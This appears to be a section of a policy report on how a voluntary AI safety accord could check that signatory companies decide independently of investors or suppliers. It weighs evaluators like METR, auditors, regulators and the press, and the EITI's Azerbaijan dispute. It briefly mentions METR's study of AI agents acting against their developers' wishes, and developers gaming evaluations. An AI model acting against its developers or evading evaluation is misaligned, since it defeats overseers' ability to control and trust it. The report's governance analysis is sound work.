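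Open ballots are the better choice for safety standards and changes to the text, where outsiders have the most reason to know each company's position. Secret ballots make more sense for electing officials or suspending a member, where a company might fear retaliation and outsiders would learn less about its conduct from its vote. In a secret ballot, the accord could publish only the totals while a verifier kept a confidential record of how each member voted. The verifier could then look for members voting as a bloc, but the sponsor would have no official record to check whether a vote it had bought was cast as agreed. This would work only if the verifier did not depend on the sponsor.

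## Who can verify that signatories act independently?

Verifying a company's independence would mean finding out who makes its decisions, whereas an audit of its AI safeguards finds out whether its controls work. A company can easily pass one check and fail the other. For example, a subsidiary might monitor its models very well but vote as its parent company tells it to. A careless developer might fail every safety audit yet be independent because it has no investor or supplier to please.

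The White House Accord provides for audits of safeguards only. It also calls for an independent board committee at each company, but "independent" here usually means that the directors are not the company's managers, so an investor's nominees might qualify. The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU code don't provide for anyone to check that signatories decide for themselves, and no other AI accord appears to do so.

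| Candidate | What it can see | What it can compel | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accord's secretariat | What members submit | Only what members agreed to in advance | Usually the members | None on independence |
| Audit firms | Accounts, contracts, board minutes | Nothing by law, but they can refuse to approve accounts | The audited company | Long in finance, none for AI accords |
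| Model evaluators | Models, safety records, some staff | Nothing | Donors or the company | Published assessments of AI risk |
| Government AI institutes | Models that companies submit | Usually nothing | Taxpayers | Tests of models before release |
| Competition authorities | Contracts, emails, board papers | Documents and testimony | Mostly taxpayers | Rulings on several AI partnerships |
| Securities authorities | Filings by companies that sell shares to the public | Disclosure | Fees on the market | Anthropic's voting terms became public this way |
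| Whistleblowers | What their jobs show them | Nothing | Nobody | Unpredictable |
| The press | Leaks and public records | Nothing | Readers, advertisers and owners | Exposed who drafted the accord |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei offered to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which is a good test of how far a company will open up voluntarily. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR.

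Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

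Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and won't need permission to publish, though Anthropic can still make redactions.

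Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An accord could adopt these criteria for a verifier, but it would have to apply them to ties with every signatory. Some of the evaluators that Anthropic names would then look less suitable. One of them, Faculty, is an AI business owned by Accenture, which agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and sells services built on Anthropic's models. Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic, has Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors. Those investments may not affect its judgement of whether a model can write malicious code, but they would be a serious problem if it had to judge whether Google or Nvidia had influenced Anthropic's vote.

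OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its promise under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise of the same employee-level access that Anthropic had offered.

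Even an evaluator with employee-level access would probably miss most of the evidence of dependence. A risk assessment team works with models, test results and incident logs, while the finance department, lawyers and board hold the documents that show an investor's veto or a supplier's right to end a contract. To check independence, METR would need shareholder agreements, supply contracts and board minutes, and it would have to talk to the people who decide how the company votes. Its exclusion from privileged material may also keep it from seeing legal advice about what an investor can demand. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would be especially useful here because few employees would describe pressure from an investor in front of a manager.

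### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A separate METR project shows that an invited evaluator can learn a lot about a company, though little of it may reach the public. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the data. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

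METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had agreed that Anthropic could do this. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

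Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company with commercial secrets to protect, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

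METR published conclusions that Anthropic might not have wanted, so its access does not seem to have made it agree with the company on everything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

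Redactions of this size are not inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That project examined the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and companies probably have less to hide from one another about that than about the causes of fast progress.

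A verifier of independence would have to ask for confidential contracts, and the other party to each contract might also object. But the verifier would need to publish only a few facts, none of which would help anyone build a better model. For instance, readers would need to know whether a supplier could cut a developer off within six months or whether an investor could veto the developer's decisions, but not the price of the servers. An accord could list in advance the facts that no member may redact.

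Deception is harder to deal with. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. In the autumn assessment, it worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data for it and discussed the analysis. Such help is valuable when a company wants an accurate answer, but a company hiding a sponsor would want an inaccurate one and might need to withhold only one email. A verifier would therefore have to choose for itself which documents to read and whom to interview.

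The companies also decide which evaluators to invite. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, with no common rules and possible conflicts of interest. Even an evaluator that receives no fee can do little of its work if it loses access.

METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. Donors fund it, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to stop working with any one company. Donations can still create a conflict of interest if a large donor owns shares in a developer, so a nonprofit verifier should publish its donors' names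 and their holdings in AI companies.

### Who can demand documents?

A competition authority can order companies to hand over documents that an evaluator would see only if the companies agreed. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff published findings on investors' rights and cloud spending, drawing on contracts that outsiders had never seen.

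Competition authorities have the strongest powers of any candidate, but they are slow and their purpose is to protect competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took about 15 months to rule on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, too long for an accord that voted several times a year. An authority might also lack grounds to act, because a sponsor could swing a vote on safety testing without reducing competition in any market. Finally, the law limits what information an authority can share with an accord's members, who are rivals.

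Securities regulators get information more routinely, though mainly from companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic's registration statement gave outsiders more information than they had before about who could outvote whom, and investors can sue if such a document misleads them. American law also requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a public company to disclose it. That rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, and no securities rule requires a company to report how it votes in an accord. A verifier should read these filings first, because they are free and companies have good reason to get them right.

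Government AI institutes know far more about models than about shareholders, and they also depend on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The US government has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as renegotiated. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to keep its framework for vetting models secret from everyone except the companies that might take part. Organisations on the left and the right asked it to publish the framework. If a verifier of independence used secret criteria, outsiders could not tell whether its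 findings were fair or favoured the companies.

A government is also a poor judge of an accord it arranged. After the lunch at the White House, an American institute would have had to decide whether six companies had signed freely or under pressure from its own country's president.

Individual legislators can ask questions but can't compel answers. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In his second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions or released the logs he asked for. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should use one to obtain the full METR report. A committee could also use a subpoena to ask about investors' influence, but its majority would decide which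 companies to pursue.

### Reporters and employees

The press has done more than any official body to expose hidden influence over voluntary AI commitments. Reporters traced the White House Accord's first draft to Zuckerberg and found that OpenAI had funded a coalition that didn't mention the funding to potential supporters. But reporters depend on sources who are willing to talk, so a lack of news about a signatory is little evidence that it is independent.

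Employees may know about pressure that no document records, such as a supplier's private warning before a contract renewal. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees of large frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. It might not protect an employee who revealed a secret promise to vote with a supplier, because the promise could be lawful and pose only an indirect danger. An accord could reduce this problem by requiring signatories to promise in their employment contracts not to punish staff for speaking to the verifier.

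### Audit firms and who pays them

Audit firms have the most relevant experience. Accounting standards require companies to disclose their dealings with related parties, including parent companies, directors and investors with significant influence. Auditors look for undisclosed dealings by reading contracts and minutes and tracing payments to their source, which is much of what a verifier would have to do. They would also need to check for ties that accountants don't normally treat as related-party relationships, such as reliance on one supplier's chips.

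The usual objection to audit firms is that their clients pay them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts from its investors. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years.

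An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the arrangement matters. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

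The economists changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how auditors were paid from the effect of repeated measurements. Its design would still suit an accord. Signatories could pay into a common fund, an outside party could assign the auditors, and a second firm could repeat some of the checks unannounced. The White House Accord instead lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did.

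### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by industry and with a majority of independent experts, that would act as an intermediary between AI companies and the people who test their models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the proposed process. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before deploying a frontier model in the United States.

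His model is FINRA, the body that regulates US stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it, and its board has more governors representing the public than the industry.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they doubt that it would be independent enough as proposed. They compare it with credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies whose debt they rate and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

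A board's independent majority may not last, because members' interests change after their appointment. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this "composition drift". On a board of 11 with six independent experts, the majority would end if one of them accepted consulting work from a developer. With eight, three would have to do so. A board should therefore start with more than a bare majority of independent members and check its members' interests every year.

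They also object that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so even an evaluator with a fully independent board could examine only what the companies chose to show it. Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, companies would contribute to testing tools that every evaluator could use, and a separate organisation would carry out the evaluations. No AI company could then influence the definition of a safe model by threatening to withhold its fees.

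Amodei prefers an agency created by Congress. Unlike METR or a voluntary body, it could demand access and punish a refusal. Its budget would depend on politicians rather than the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points to a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, after which every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could dismiss the head of an AI agency for ruling against a favoured company. The decision also weakens the FINRA model, since the president now controls the SEC too.

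Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would copy the board that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' professional bodies set up its predecessor in London in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the predecessor's rules until the organisation changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, and the new members gave up their ties to accounting firms and worked full time, paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has had a veto over who sits on the board but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

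The history suggests that an industry body can become more independent if someone whose approval it needs insists on it. That could take a long time, and no government has yet used its approval this way with AI companies.

As of early December 2026, no one had set up an AI equivalent of FINRA. In July, the White House was reviewing a proposal for one, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By mid-September, according to Gadinis, the Treasury's version would have reported to a Treasury official. The White House Accord followed two weeks later and included no regulator. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would lack government oversight, the part of FINRA's design that restrains the industry most. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, so two of the three founders would be financially tied from the start.

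### Oil, mining and independent campaigners

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) already checks whether some of its participants are controlled by others. Its member countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay to their governments. In each country, a group of officials, companies and civil-society organisations oversees the work. The civil-society organisations are there to challenge the officials and companies, which they can't do if a ministry or a mining company directs them.

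The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) requires civil-society members to be independent of government and companies, both in how they operate and in the policies they support. Each group must also choose its own representatives. The EITI tests compliance through a process called validation.

1. The national group collects evidence, including how each side chose its representatives.
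2. The EITI's international secretariat invites comments from anyone who has a view, and interviews the people involved.
3. The secretariat assesses whether campaigners can speak, organise, raise money and influence decisions without fear or obstruction. It considers national laws as well as what happens in meetings.
4. The national group comments on a draft.
5. The EITI's international board makes the final decision and publishes it. A country that does badly on civil society can face suspension even if its financial data are good.

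The best-known dispute was over Azerbaijan. In 2009 it became the first country to meet all the EITI's requirements. In 2014 its government froze the bank accounts of several civil-society organisations and tightened its control over foreign grants, on which many of them relied. The EITI downgraded the country in April 2015 and told it what to change. The government eased some of its rules on grants, but in March 2017 the board decided that the changes were not enough and suspended the country. Azerbaijan called the decision unfair and left the initiative the next day.

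Azerbaijan and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) disagreed about what independence requires. Azerbaijan was still publishing its oil revenues, and campaigners still had seats on the national group, but the EITI looked at whether they could use those seats without suffering for it. A verifier of an AI accord would need to do the same with, for example, a small developer that had its own vote but would lose its only source of computing power if it voted against its supplier.

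The outcome was less encouraging. The suspension came nearly three years after the crackdown. Leaving freed the government from the EITI's demands and did Azerbaijan little harm. Seven months after it left, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry the country's gas to Europe. Local campaigners lost an international body that had been pressing their case. An AI accord would face a similar problem if it punished a dependent signatory by releasing it from its safety promises. This is another reason to suspend the signatory's vote and leave its promises in force.

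Interference with campaigners is easier for the EITI to detect than secret control of a signatory would be for an AI accord. Frozen accounts and restrictive laws are visible, and campaigners have every reason to complain about them, but a company that has secretly agreed to follow a sponsor will say that it is content. The EITI also requires member countries to disclose the real owners of companies with oil, gas or mining rights. That requirement is a closer match for the problem of secret control, and an accord could use both methods.

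The EITI has some of the conflicts of interest it looks for. Governments and companies help fund it and sit on its board alongside campaigners, so countries that will face validation themselves take part in judging others. A country can appeal against a decision to a meeting of the members, who have the same interests.

### Who checks the verifier?

Any verifier could come to depend on a sponsor, and so could a second body that monitored the first. No arrangement removes this problem completely, but an accord can make the verifier harder to influence and make any influence easier for others to notice.

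Suppose there is a 10% chance that a sponsor secretly controls a certain signatory. A verifier would discover such control 70% of the time and never makes a false accusation. If it reports that it found nothing, the chance of hidden control falls to about 3%. But if the verifier fears for its funding and stays silent about half of what it discovers, the same report lowers the chance only to about 7%. Readers who assume the verifier discloses everything it finds would still believe the chance is 3%.

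An honest second verifier with its own sources would reduce the 3% to about 1%. But it would add almost nothing if it read the same documents and interviewed the same people as the first, because it would miss the same evidence. Similarly, METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, but any mistake in its methods could affect every result.

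Mixed funding makes a threat to withdraw money less effective. If six signatories funded the verifier equally, it would lose 17% of its budget if one stopped paying. If the six provided only a third of the money, and governments and foundations the rest, it would lose less than 6%. Paying several years in advance would weaken the threat further. Governments and foundations can have their own interests, so no single donor should provide so much that withdrawing it would threaten the verifier's work.

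Rotating verifiers keeps them from becoming too close to the companies they check, but each new verifier has to learn how those companies work. Model evaluators would be hard to rotate often. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and many of the people with the right skills have worked for the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Checking independence mainly requires corporate lawyers and forensic accountants, and there are many more of them. An accord could require them to rotate every five years, as American law requires of audit partners.

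Signatories should not appoint the verifier, since a sponsor with enough votes would choose a friendly one. They could ask outside bodies, such as a bar association and an accounting regulator, to nominate candidates, and let each signatory reject one candidate. If signatories could reject more than one, a sponsor could eliminate every candidate who worried it. Only the outside bodies should be able to dismiss the verifier.

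A company might still refuse to show its contracts to the verifier. An accord is not enforceable in court, but each signatory could also sign an enforceable contract with the verifier. In one version of the coordinated pausing scheme, each developer would sign a similar contract with a common auditor. The verifier's contract would have to set out which records it can read and how it protects them, because a collection of rival companies' contracts would attract thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

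Publishing the verifier's reasons is probably the best safeguard, because it lets outsiders check the verifier's work without redoing it. In each report, the verifier should state what it asked for, what the company refused to show, and which test of control or dependence it applied. If the verifier then treated two similar investments differently, competitors and reporters could ask why. METR's disclosures about redactions are a useful start, though readers of its November report still had to take much of the evidence on trust.

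If the verifier finds that a sponsor controls a company, that company should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the finding. Other signatories should have the same right when the verifier clears a company, because a verifier influenced by a sponsor is more likely to overlook that sponsor's companies than to accuse them.
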